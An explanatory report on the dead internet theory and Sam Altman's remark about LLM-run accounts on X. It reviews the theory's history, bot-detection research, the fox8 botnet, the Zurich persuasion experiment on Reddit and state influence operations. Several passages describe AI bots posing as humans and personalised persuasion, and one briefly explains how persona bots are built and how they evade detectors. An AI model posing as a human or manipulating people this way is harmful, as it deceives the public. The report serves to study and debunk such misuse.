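# Sam Altman's worry about the dead internet theory

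## What did Sam Altman say, and what is the dead internet theory?

The dead internet theory is the idea that most activity and content online comes from machines, not people. It started on anonymous message boards around 2019, took its familiar form in a long forum post in 2021, and for a while interested mainly conspiracy theorists and the journalists who write about them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought it up on X (formerly Twitter) on 3 September 2025. He wrote that "i never took the dead internet theory that seriously", but "it seems like ...".

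A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. ChatGPT and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. On an LLM-run social media account, an LLM writes and publishes the posts with little or no human involvement. An account is not LLM-run just because its owner asks ChatGPT to tidy up a post before publishing it.

Altman's post is a single sentence with no figure or source, and the word "seems" suggests he was describing an impression. He was talking about accounts on one platform, and he did not say that they outnumbered the human ones or mention any plot. "A lot" is vague on a site with hundreds of millions of accounts, where a million LLM-run accounts would seem like a lot to anybody but could be less than one per cent of the total. OpenAI may well know something about how its customers use its models on social media, but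 Altman did not cite any such information. He is also famous and has a large following, so he presumably attracts more automated replies than most users do, and his own experience of X is probably a poor sample of the site.

The coverage made stronger claims than the post did. *Sam Altman Says He's Suddenly Worried Dead Internet Theory Is Coming True* (Frank Landymore, 2025) called him worried, a word Altman had not used. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss suggests the ‘dead internet theory’ might be correct* was about as strong, and The Daily Dot's *Worldcoin founder says* (2025) had a subheading in which Altman "pronounces the internet dead". LADbible's *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026) quoted Altman's sentence again in October 2026, thirteen months after he posted it, in a story about AI-generated influencers. Some readers will therefore have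 encountered it as recent news. Altman returned to the subject later in September 2025, and Kappan's *On dead classrooms* reports that he admitted assuming some online content was fake even when he knew it was real.

Users on X mostly responded with ridicule. One parodied ChatGPT's flattering style, beginning "You're absolutely right!" The most common reply, according to Landymore, was a photograph of the comedian Tim Robinson in a hot dog costume. It comes from a sketch in which a man who has obviously crashed a hot-dog-shaped car insists that everyone is trying to find the person responsible. PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman dons metaphorical hot dog suit* (2025) collected blunter replies, including "Yeah dummy it's your fault".

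The jokes imply a serious charge, that OpenAI caused what Altman was remarking on. This seems fair as a general claim. The Independent pointed out that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a run of similar products and made it much easier for both honest and malicious users to generate posts automatically. The charge is weaker when applied to the particular accounts Altman had noticed, because nobody in the reported replies showed which models ran them, and anyone can download an open model and run it without OpenAI's knowledge. PC Gamer likened Altman to an arsonist remarking on the heat, though a car manufacturer complaining about traffic is perhaps a closer comparison.

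The Independent reported that some people suggested Altman's post had to do with World (formerly Worldcoin), a company he founded in 2019 that scans people's eyes so they can prove they are human. PC Gamer thought it more likely that he was needling Elon Musk on Musk's own network, since Musk's AI company xAI had recently sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's exclusive position on iPhones. Both guesses are plausible, but the only evidence offered for either was that Altman had a motive. His motive also has no bearing on whether X has a great many LLM-run accounts.

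### From the imageboards to The Atlantic

Nobody knows who came up with the theory. Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory* traces it to an anonymous post of 16 September 2019 on either 4chan or Wizardchan, which are imageboards (forums where people post pictures and short messages, usually without names). On 25 September 2020, somebody shared the post on /x/, 4chan's board for the paranormal, asked what others thought of it, and got more than 330 replies over the next few days. Dazed's *4chan dead internet theory conspiracy foresaw the death of the internet* gives the same history, with the same uncertainty about where the post first appeared. An academic survey, *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), traces the theory only to "online forums and communities in the late 2010s and early 2020s".

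The version that spread came from a user called IlluminatiPirate, who started a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe in January 2021. IlluminatiPirate drew on the earlier imageboard posts and added a good deal. Much of the thread complains that the internet had been lively in 2007 but was "entirely sterile" by 2021. It looked gigantic but was "like a hot air balloon with nothing inside", a line that Built In's *What Is the Dead Internet Theory?* quotes. IlluminatiPirate thought the internet had died in 2016 or early 2017.

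Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) reproduces the main passages of IlluminatiPirate's explanation. IlluminatiPirate claimed that AI had created much of the content people took for human work, and that bots had spread it, perhaps with help from influencers paid by corporations that were working with the government. (A bot is any program that acts online automatically, with or without a language model.) The alleged aim was to control what people think and get them to buy things. IlluminatiPirate's larger conclusion was that the US government was engaged in an "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population".

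As evidence, the thread relied on a 2018 New York magazine article, "How Much of the Internet Is Fake? Turns Out ...". Its most memorable example, which The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* retells, concerned the software YouTube uses to distinguish real views from fake ones produced by bots. Some employees feared "the Inversion", a point at which fake views would become so common that the software would start to treat bots as normal and flag humans as fake. The worry was real, but it concerned video views and is not evidence about who makes the videos. From the beginning, believers used evidence about traffic to support a claim about content, and people have continued to do so.

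The journalist Kaitlyn Tiffany (2021) brought the thread to a general audience with *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True*, an Atlantic article that also ran under the headline "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago". Tiffany opened with Twitter accounts that posted variations on one sentiment. One post, "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand", got 16,000 likes. Another, "i hate texting just come live with me", got nearly 33,000. A third post, about wanting a kiss, got more than 48,000. The accounts had similar girlish names and profile pictures, and some Twitter users cited them as proof of the theory.

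A bot operator with a template would produce near-identical posts, but so would teenagers or marketers who have noticed that a certain sentence gets tens of thousands of likes. Tiffany did not believe the theory, but thought it differed from most online conspiracy theories in having "a morsel of truth to it". In the same article, Caroline Busta, the founder of the media platform New Models, called the conspiratorial part a "paranoid fantasy" but agreed with the overarching idea.

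### With the plot and without it

Busta's distinction between the theory's two claims is the important one. IlluminatiPirate claimed that machines have displaced people online, and that somebody arranged this to manipulate everyone else. The full version of the theory includes both claims, but most of the current argument, including everything Altman wrote, concerns only the first.

The claim that bots have displaced people and the claim that a government planned it need different evidence. If X published its records and every account but yours turned out to be a bot, that would prove displacement, at least on X, but it would not show that a government was responsible. Thousands of unconnected spammers, each seeking advertising money, would produce much the same result as one conspirator with a large budget. Proving a plot would require evidence of orders, payments or shared infrastructure,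 or testimony from a defector, and IlluminatiPirate had none of these.

Advertising revenue is also a good explanation for the bots, and it requires no conspiracy. Posts that attract clicks and comments earn money from ads, and bots can produce both the posts and the clicks, so people build them. Boing Boing made this point as early as 2021, writing that the urge to sell things by means of data and algorithms is "all pretty out in the open".

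The dates also count against the full version. If the internet died in 2016 or 2017, machines must have been passing for people on a vast scale about six years before ChatGPT, when no publicly available program could keep up a convincing conversation for long. A believer can reply that the government secretly had better AI than everyone else, but the theory would then fit any evidence and make no predictions that could be tested.

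Hal Berghel, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, made the best-known attempt to save the theory's credible parts. In "Generative AI is Breathing New Life Into the Dead Internet Theory", published in the magazine *Computer* in January 2026, he described a "leaner" theory, "stripped of paranoia, prejudice, politics and polemic". In this version, algorithms and generative AI produce a lot of content, which is crowding out human work. Some people cannot tell the two apart, and mistrust and misinformation follow. Berghel thinks that conspiracy theorists have attached absurd conclusions to these observations, but that it would be a serious mistake to reject the observations as well.

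Even without a grand conspiracy, some groups do manipulate people online. Berghel's leading example, according to UNLV (2026), is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Its operators use generative AI to produce fake news. They also practise "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it and repeat it to their users. This campaign is deliberate and organised, but it is one of many, which is far from one group controlling the whole internet. Berghel argues that the core theory predicted this sort of thing. That seems generous, because the forum thread claimed the internet was already dead in 2016.

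The lean version is harder to test than the original theory. The original was a claim about *most* of the internet, which could turn out to be false, but "crowding out" has no threshold. It is unclear whether human content is being crowded out if machines produce a tenth of new pages, or if they produce half but hardly anyone reads them. The lean version is easier to defend partly because it commits its defenders to less. Anyone who says the theory is "coming true" should say which version they mean and how much would be enough.

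Carlos Diaz Ruiz, in a chapter of *Market-Oriented Disinformation Research* (2025), divides the theory into "weak" and "strong" versions, which are easy to confuse with the versions described here. In his weak version, a group of elites uses bots to shape public discussion. That still includes the conspiracy, so it is close to what this report calls the full version. In his strong version, which Altman's post doesn't address, a catastrophe has already destroyed society, and some entity, possibly aliens or an advanced AI, keeps the survivors online so that they won't notice.

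At the opposite extreme, Jake Renzella and Vlada Rozova, AI researchers at the University of New South Wales, read the theory very mildly. In The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web*, they say it is "not really claiming" that most of your personal interactions online are fake. Their reading is sensible as advice to be sceptical of what one sees on social media, but it is hard to reconcile with IlluminatiPirate's description of the internet as "empty and devoid of people".

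### What changed after ChatGPT

Before late 2022, governments, corporations and people with technical skill were the obvious suspects in any story about a fake internet, because only they could build convincing bots. ChatGPT then let anyone with a browser generate fluent text. The reputation and meaning of the dead internet theory changed quite quickly after that.

Commentators treated the theory as closer to the truth in 2024 than in 2023. In the summer of 2023, Robert Mariani wrote in The New Atlantis that it was a mix of sincere conspiracy theory and "creepypasta", horror stories that internet users share and embellish. Mariani found it fun, "but it's not true, at least not yet". Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024) described a conspiratorial joke "edging ever closer to reality". In a 2024 Guardian piece quoted by The Week, Alex Hern wrote that the theory "wasn't wrong" in 2021 but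 "just too soon". Hern argued that the internet felt dead in 2021 because people had learned how to please the algorithms and were behaving like robots, while by 2024 "the robots are posting like people".

Mariani's "not yet" was based on AutoGPT, a program that had just appeared. Built on OpenAI's model GPT-4, it could search the internet, write and run its own code, and string tasks together towards a goal. Programs like this, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as browsing sites and filling in forms, without a person directing each step, are now called AI agents. Mariani reasoned that if an agent could do market research and build websites, it could also pose as a human being on social media. The essay then describes the year 2026 in a scenario presented as fiction: open forums are full of bots, people retreat into invitation-only groups, and every large platform demands some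 proof of identity. Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies made a bolder forecast in 2022, saying that if a model like GPT-3 were to "get loose", between 99% and 99.9% of online content might be AI-generated by some point between 2025 and 2030.

Scholars changed their definitions at about the same time. The glossary of the 2023 book *The Metaweb* still defined the theory as a conspiracy theory about AI-generated content that serves "to manipulate the world population". Yoshija Walter's 2024 opinion piece in the journal *AI & Society* described only AI content and AI-driven interaction, without the manipulators, and later academics have tended to follow Walter. Tec de Monterrey's *The dead internet theory* gathers three recent scholarly definitions, none of which includes a government plot, though one mentions "corporate agendas". Ordinary usage has changed in a similar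 way. The Daily Dot distinguishes "full adherents", who believe in a coordinated attempt to push people out, from casual users of the phrase, who mean only that bots are becoming the majority.

So people who say in 2026 that the theory is coming true usually mean a part that its inventor, IlluminatiPirate, regarded as the preamble. It is misleading to say that this vindicates him, because New York magazine and plenty of other non-conspiracists were already saying the part that has gained support.

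Not everyone accepts the theory. Live Science's *What is the dead internet theory?* found "no compelling evidence" for it and concluded that the internet is not dead, "at least not yet". Some of its reasons hold up. Viral posts resurface for years, and people writing to rank well in search engines can sound like machines. It also argued that clumsy grammar, bad spelling and blunders such as advice to put glue in pizza sauce would give AI content away. That argument has dated, because readers can no longer identify AI writing by its spelling. A Forbes article summarised by The Week objected that human influencers set trends and bots copy them. That objection also looks weaker now. In October 2026, LADbible reported on the Instagram account of "Jean Philanthrope", an AI-generated man who shadow-boxes in front of AI-generated landmarks. The account had about 238,000 followers and already had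 an imitator.

The most prominent person to side with the theory after Altman was Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of the discussion site Reddit who now invests in start-ups. Sasha Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, reports that he told the TBPN podcast in October 2025 that "so much of the internet is now just dead", "whether it's botted, whether it's quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". He thought "proof of life", meaning live viewers and live content, had become valuable for holding people's attention, and he expected a new generation of "verifiably human" social media. His model was the group chat, where he said people now get their best information.

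Rogelberg writes that Altman had come to "a similar conclusion", but Ohanian's claim was much broader, since he spoke of the internet rather than accounts on X. He also had a much wider idea of what counts as dead. "Quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop" covers stale motivational posts that real people wrote, perhaps with some help from a chatbot, which may be tedious without being fake. Like Altman, he offered an impression and no measurement, though he had some experience to draw on. He later gained more when he and Kevin Rose relaunched Digg, an old rival of Reddit, in January 2026. They closed it two months later, blaming an "unprecedented bot problem" among other things.

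### Four questions in place of one

The question of whether the internet is dead is too broad to answer, and writers who try tend to use whichever figure is at hand. Rogelberg says that data from security firms "increasingly confirms the worldview" of IlluminatiPirate, and cites Cloudflare, which attributed nearly a third of internet traffic to bots, and Imperva, which put the non-human share at nearly half. Live Science sets Imperva's traffic figure beside estimates that 57.1% of sentences on the web are machine translations and that 13.1% of websites host AI-generated content. It says the studies contradict one another, but these figures don't show that, because they measure different things. *Dream machine* (2026) treats traffic and text as one measure when it argues that the balance between humans and machines had "quietly inverted" by October 2025, based on a non-human share of half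 the traffic and a roughly even split in the authorship of new articles.

It is better to break the worry into four questions, each of which somebody can try to measure.

Altman raised the question of who runs online accounts. Answering it means counting how many accounts bots run, but the platform holds the best evidence, such as how an account signs in and what software it uses, so outsiders have to judge by what the account posts. Counting accounts also doesn't show how active they are, and one bot can post more in a day than a thousand people do.

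Another question is who wrote a given post, page or article. The answer can differ from the answer about who runs the account, because a real person can paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT, and a simple bot can repost something a human wrote. In this report, "AI-generated text" means text that a language model wrote *or revised*, unless a study counts only text that came entirely from a model. Researchers usually identify it with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a given text.

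Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly clears. Both strongly affect estimates of how much AI text there is. If AI wrote 100 of a hypothetical 1,000 posts, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 human posts. A researcher who counted all 135 flagged posts as AI would report 13.5% instead of the true 10%, and a third of those posts would be human. On a forum with no AI text, the same detector would still flag about 5% of posts.

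A careful researcher can correct for this. Let the false-alarm rate be one minus the specificity, here 0.05. Then

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, the right answer. The correction is only as good as the two numbers that go into it, however. Researchers measure sensitivity and specificity on texts whose origin they know, and a detector that did well on the output of last year's models may do worse on this year's.

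Traffic consists of the requests that programs send to a website for pages, images or other data. Many of the bots that send these requests never post anything. For example, search engine crawlers fetch pages to index them, and monitoring scripts check every minute whether a site is still up. An AI agent that compares train fares also counts as a machine, even when it does so at a person's request. A site could therefore get 90% of its requests from bots even if people wrote all of its posts.

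The first two questions concern *prevalence*, the share of existing accounts, posts or pages that are machine-made. The third concerns *exposure*, the machine-made share of what people actually see, read or hear. Exposure can be lower or higher than prevalence. If a website has 900 AI-generated pages that nobody opens and 100 human-made ones that get all the visitors, its prevalence is 90% and its visitors' exposure is zero. Jean Philanthrope is an example of the reverse, because a single account would make no noticeable difference to a count of Instagram accounts, yet some 238,000 people follow this one.

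## How many social media accounts are run by language models?

Altman's claim that language models run a lot of accounts on X is almost certainly true in absolute numbers, since X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, ten months after he posted it. But nobody appears to have published a credible recent estimate of the share of accounts that language models run, on X or any other large network, and most of the figures in circulation measure something else.

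### How an LLM-run account works

A fairly simple program can run a social media account with an LLM. The operator writes a prompt (instructions to the model in ordinary language) describing a persona, such as a nurse in Ohio who loves dogs and distrusts banks. The program collects posts from the site, such as everything a few famous people publish, and sends each one to the model along with the prompt. The model writes a reply in the nurse's voice, and the program publishes it. The operator can then copy this setup to a thousand other accounts, each with its own persona, and leave them running unattended. Simpler code can choose whom to follow and what to repost without a language model.

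Operators mostly want money or influence. Some seek advertising income or website visitors, and others seek people to defraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) begins its case studies with romance scams, in which a fraudster wins somebody's affection and then asks for money. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators, probably in China, had ChatGPT write posts criticising American data centres in the voices of invented Americans. Those accounts may not have been strictly LLM-run, because somebody could have copied the text across by hand.

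### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented example is a botnet, a group of bots under common control, that used ChatGPT on Twitter in 2023. Its operator did not filter out ChatGPT's refusals, which at that time often included the phrase "as an AI language model", so the bots posted them like any other reply. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since 76 of the 100 they checked by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

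Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which is not the real news outlet fox8.com. The sites republished articles from publications such as Vox and Forbes, and their pop-ups prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the three and named the group after fox8.news.

The operator had tried to make the accounts look human. Many posted selfies copied from elsewhere on the web, and most had profile descriptions, commonly about cryptocurrency. On average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets. But the fox8 accounts all had a similar mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, while the mix varied widely among human accounts, which suggests that one program was choosing what the fox8 accounts did. They also followed one another in a dense network and replied to one another about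 twelve times as often as the other accounts that had used the phrase did.

Of the tweets that Yang and Menczer collected from the fox8 accounts, 1,205 showed that a language model had written them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT was declining to write something harmful. ChatGPT had no reason to decline harmless requests, and the resulting tweets would have looked ordinary, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that the operator mostly wanted abuse.

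Botometer, a program that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, missed nearly all of these accounts. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, gave scores near zero even to the tweets with text identifying them as AI output. OpenAI's detector at the time looked more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and found a cut-off that separated the 1,140 bots from an equal number of human accounts fairly well.

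Yang and Menczer then applied the same cut-off to a random sample of Twitter accounts from May 2023. The detector flagged 815 (41%) of the 1,986 accounts that had at least one usable tweet in English. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored both "thank you" and "amen" well above the cut-off. If hardly any of the 1,986 accounts were run by LLMs, the detector's false-alarm rate was around 40%, which is too high to tell whether LLMs ran none of Twitter's accounts or 1% of them.

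Yang and Menczer thought such bots were still rare in 2023, but that fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". Their method could catch only operators who forgot to filter out refusals, and they expected later operators to add a filter or use models that never refuse. The same search today would presumably find mostly refusals that people posted as jokes.

### Why outsiders cannot give a firm figure

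*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an estimate that 9–15% of Twitter users were bots as of 2017. The estimate covers bots of every kind and dates from five years before ChatGPT, when Twitter had a different owner, so we can't use it to determine how many accounts LLMs run now.

Newer work is no more useful for this purpose, but it illustrates why the numbers vary so much. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that uses an account's behaviour to estimate the probability that it is a bot. In a public sample of 100 Twitter accounts, 16 scored above 0.5 and six scored above 0.7. A journalist could therefore report that either 16% or 6% of accounts are bots, depending on the cut-off. The sample is also so small that chance alone could move the 16% to anywhere between about 10% and 24%. The paper presents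 this only as a rough check on the classifier, because nobody had established which of the 100 accounts were bots.

The accounts that scored highest had handles like Richard37226643 and very few followers or posts. They may well be bots, but they aren't the kind Altman was complaining about, because accounts that post so little don't need a language model.

Better data would help researchers. They used to collect tweets for free through Twitter's API, an interface that lets programs request data from a site. The company ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their study or find new botnets. The 100 accounts in the 2026 test came from TwiBot-20, a dataset older than ChatGPT. Its successor, TwiBot-22, covers a million users, but its "bot" and "human" labels came from combining hand-written rules with the outputs of seven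 earlier classifiers. A new detector's score on TwiBot-22 therefore partly measures how closely it matches those classifiers. A detector that scores well may still miss bots that all seven would have missed, and LLM-run accounts are the most likely candidates.

Bots have also become harder to detect. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of the field, describes detectors that were more than 98% accurate on traditional bots but had more trouble as bots adopted language models. A natural response is to focus less on what an account writes and more on what it does. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) relies partly on the tendency of LLM-driven bots to post, repost or reply many times in quick succession. It also measures how far a file-compression program can shrink the record of an account's actions. A repetitive record, such as reply, reply, repost, reply, reply, repost,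 shrinks more than a varied one. An operator who learns of these methods can add random pauses and vary the order of the account's actions.

Even with perfect data, researchers could disagree about which accounts count as LLM-run. An estate agent might generate a week's posts with ChatGPT every Monday and schedule them, or a student might click to approve each reply that a program drafts. Other accounts alternate between their owner and a bot. When X announced its removal of chatbot accounts, one user complained about replies from accounts that "only occasionally use that kind of automation". Two researchers with identical records could easily reach totals that differ by a factor of several, depending on whether they include these mixed cases.

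### X's own removals

X can see much more than outsiders can, so its removals are better evidence. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced the removal of the 42,000 accounts in July 2026. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes him objecting to people using AI to engage with users automatically "without a human in the loop". That is close to the definition of an LLM-run account, so this is the most relevant number available.

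The 42,000 accounts are also a small share of X, about one in 10,000 if X has around 400 million accounts. The true number must be higher, because X can remove only the accounts it has identified, and one user replied that it felt as if there were "millions more left". Outsiders can't check that feeling or X's method. But even 42,000 accounts would produce 4.2 million replies a day if each wrote 100, and somebody as prominent as Altman might well notice them.

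A much bigger figure comes from Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs. According to Engadget's *X says it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024*, he told the British parliament's foreign affairs committee that X had suspended 800 million accounts over 12 months for manipulation and spam. This is probably more than the number of people who use X, but it doesn't show that most of the site is fake. Suspended accounts are no longer active, and a spammer who loses one can open another within minutes, so a single persistent operator might use up thousands in a year. Many may have lasted only briefly and reached nobody. The figure also doesn't distinguish accounts that used a language model from those that repeatedly posted the same link.

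Fernández's figure for 2024 also doesn't fit well with the written data X gave Parliament. X reported 465.9 million suspensions for "Platform Manipulation and Spam" between October 2023 and September 2024, and 282.6 million for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" over the following 12 months. Those two periods include all of 2024, yet they total 748.5 million, less than Fernández gave for 2024 alone. The new category is perhaps narrower than the old one, with some kinds of spam now counted elsewhere. If so, the apparent fall of 183 million is no evidence that X has fewer bots.

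### Bots on Reddit and Digg

An experiment on Reddit suggests that a smaller, strictly moderated forum is no harder for bots to enter than a large, open site like X. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum has 3.8 million members and extensive rules, including a ban on AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments there without telling anyone. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of comments at more than 1,700.

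The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, which Administrata reposted, revealed that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. It also reported that, to personalise some replies, another LLM read the posting history of whoever had started the discussion and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

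The moderators found out because the researchers told them. Keen online debaters had argued with the accounts for four months, apparently without exposing the project. That is good evidence that LLM-written comments can pass as human, but 1,700 comments in four months is only about 14 a day, so we can learn very little from this case about how common such comments are. The people who argued with a fictitious assault survivor would probably see no reason to leave these accounts out of a count of LLM-run accounts. A strict count would exclude them, however, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison (2025) noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

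The main ethical objection was that nobody had consented to take part, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. In a statement quoted by Ho (2025), Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and it later issued formal legal demands against the researchers. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the subject's "high societal importance" made the study crucial.

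Their defence has some merit, because people behave differently when they know they may be arguing with a machine, and a propagandist would not ask permission either. But the importance of AI persuasion doesn't explain why the bots had to pose as survivors of sexual assault, and people who had come to the forum for a sincere argument had no chance to opt out. Anyone who deceives strangers for an important enough reason could offer a similar defence.

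Ohanian and Rose's relaunched Digg, where users vote links up or down, opened to the public on 14 January 2026, and spam started within hours. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* quotes a closing statement by the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who wrote that spammers had noticed at once that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". Google still trusted the old domain, so a link from Digg could help another website rank higher in search results. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, according to Chowdhry, in *Digg*. It announced in mid-March that it was closing. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) quotes Mezzell on the difficulty of running such a site "when you can't trust that the votes, the comments, and the engagement" are real.

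Bots were only part of the reason Digg failed. Its post on X, quoted by The Daily Dot, said that the company had not found "the right product-market fit", which is how start-ups usually say that too few people wanted their product. Bots are also a more flattering explanation for failure than a lack of interest. The number of bans is reported without the total number of accounts, and a bot can vote without using a language model. Still, Digg was an unusually easy target because it had an old site's standing with Google but, like a new site, few real users. Bots could outnumber people fairly quickly on a site like that. That doesn't mean they could do the same on X, where the same number of bots would be a small share of hundreds of millions of users.

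### State campaigns and the conspiracy claim

In the full version of the dead internet theory, somebody is also in charge of the bots. Governments are the obvious candidates, and several have started to use AI in their covert campaigns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two such operations. In one, Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They secretly controlled a research platform called the Social Research Center and recruited local staff who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that these employees, not an AI, appear to have produced much of the center's published material. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write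 scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

Their most successful trick hardly depended on AI. The operators said they had sent schools in Lima a fake email from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian report that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Because a politician had responded in public, OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread. This was the highest rating it had given to a campaign it had disrupted,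 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for some events they had nothing to do with. This doesn't suggest that they control what people around the world read.

The other operation came from Iran, and OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a firm for hire. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors, and got nearly 100 published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

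That contrast is informative because the same people were pushing similar material by both routes. OpenAI also reported that, among the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI sees only campaigns that use its products and get caught, so its sample isn't representative. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that swarms of bots control the population.

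Other campaigns had little reach. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which was behind the data centre posts. OpenAI found no evidence that either group's posts had spread widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its typical posts drew few views, according to Bitdefender, though some of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

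X has found larger networks. In August 2026 it identified about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, only 200 of which were posting against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. In October, before the American midterm elections, it suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). Russia may have operated on a far greater scale in 2024. Engadget's account of the parliamentary evidence reports that Russia was allegedly behind most of the accounts flooding X with spam. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) makes the weaker claim that Russia was the most active manipulator, followed by Iran and China.

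People who believe the full version of the theory are right that governments secretly manipulate people online, and that some use many fake accounts to do it. But the evidence for a single plan is no better than it was in 2021. Russia, Iran and China have different aims and targets, and at least one of the operators seems to be a contractor who would work for anyone. It is also unclear how much any of them achieve. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, but treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

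IlluminatiPirate accused the American government, but these reports include no American operations. That is weak evidence that there are none, because OpenAI and X are American companies that have mostly reported on America's rivals. Even if someone found a secret American campaign, it would be one of many competing campaigns, and showing that it ran the others would take much more evidence.

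## Why can posts written by people look machine-made?

Five days after his remark about LLM-run accounts, Altman posted about fakeness on X again, this time mostly blaming people. He had been reading comments praising Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's rival tool, Claude Code. Altman wrote that he assumed the comments were "all fake/bots", even though he knew Codex was growing quickly and "the trend here is real". Lake (2025) quotes the post in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* and says it appeared on a Monday, which makes the date 8 September 2025.

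Altman thought there were several reasons. Real people had "picked up quirks of LLM-speak", and the "Extremely Online crowd" tends to drift together, so its members say similar things at the same time. Opinion about AI swings between "it's so over" and "we're so back". Social media platforms push for engagement, and some pay creators who get it. Other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning they had faked grassroots opinion, and this had made him "extra sensitive". He added that there were "a bunch more" reasons, "including probably some bots". As a result, he said, AI discussion on Twitter and Reddit "feels very fake" in a way that it hadn't a year or two earlier.

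Bots come last on this list, in brackets, whereas Altman's post of 3 September mentioned only bots. The new post is more careful, but it isn't impartial. Gizmodo's *Dead Internet Theory Lives* pointed out that the post also let Altman mention how well his own product was doing. He also didn't name the companies that had supposedly astroturfed OpenAI.

The growth of Codex makes real enthusiasm a likely explanation for the comments, though it doesn't prove they were genuine, since bots can promote a popular product too. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* quotes a Reddit user who asked, "Is it possible to switch to codex without posting a topic on Reddit?" If hundreds of customers announce the same decision in the same place, their posts will look like a campaign even if nobody organised one.

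The effects of the hype cycle and creators' pay on this impression are hard to measure. Researchers have made more progress on the claim about LLM-speak and on how reliably readers can tell that something is fake.

### Do people now talk like ChatGPT?

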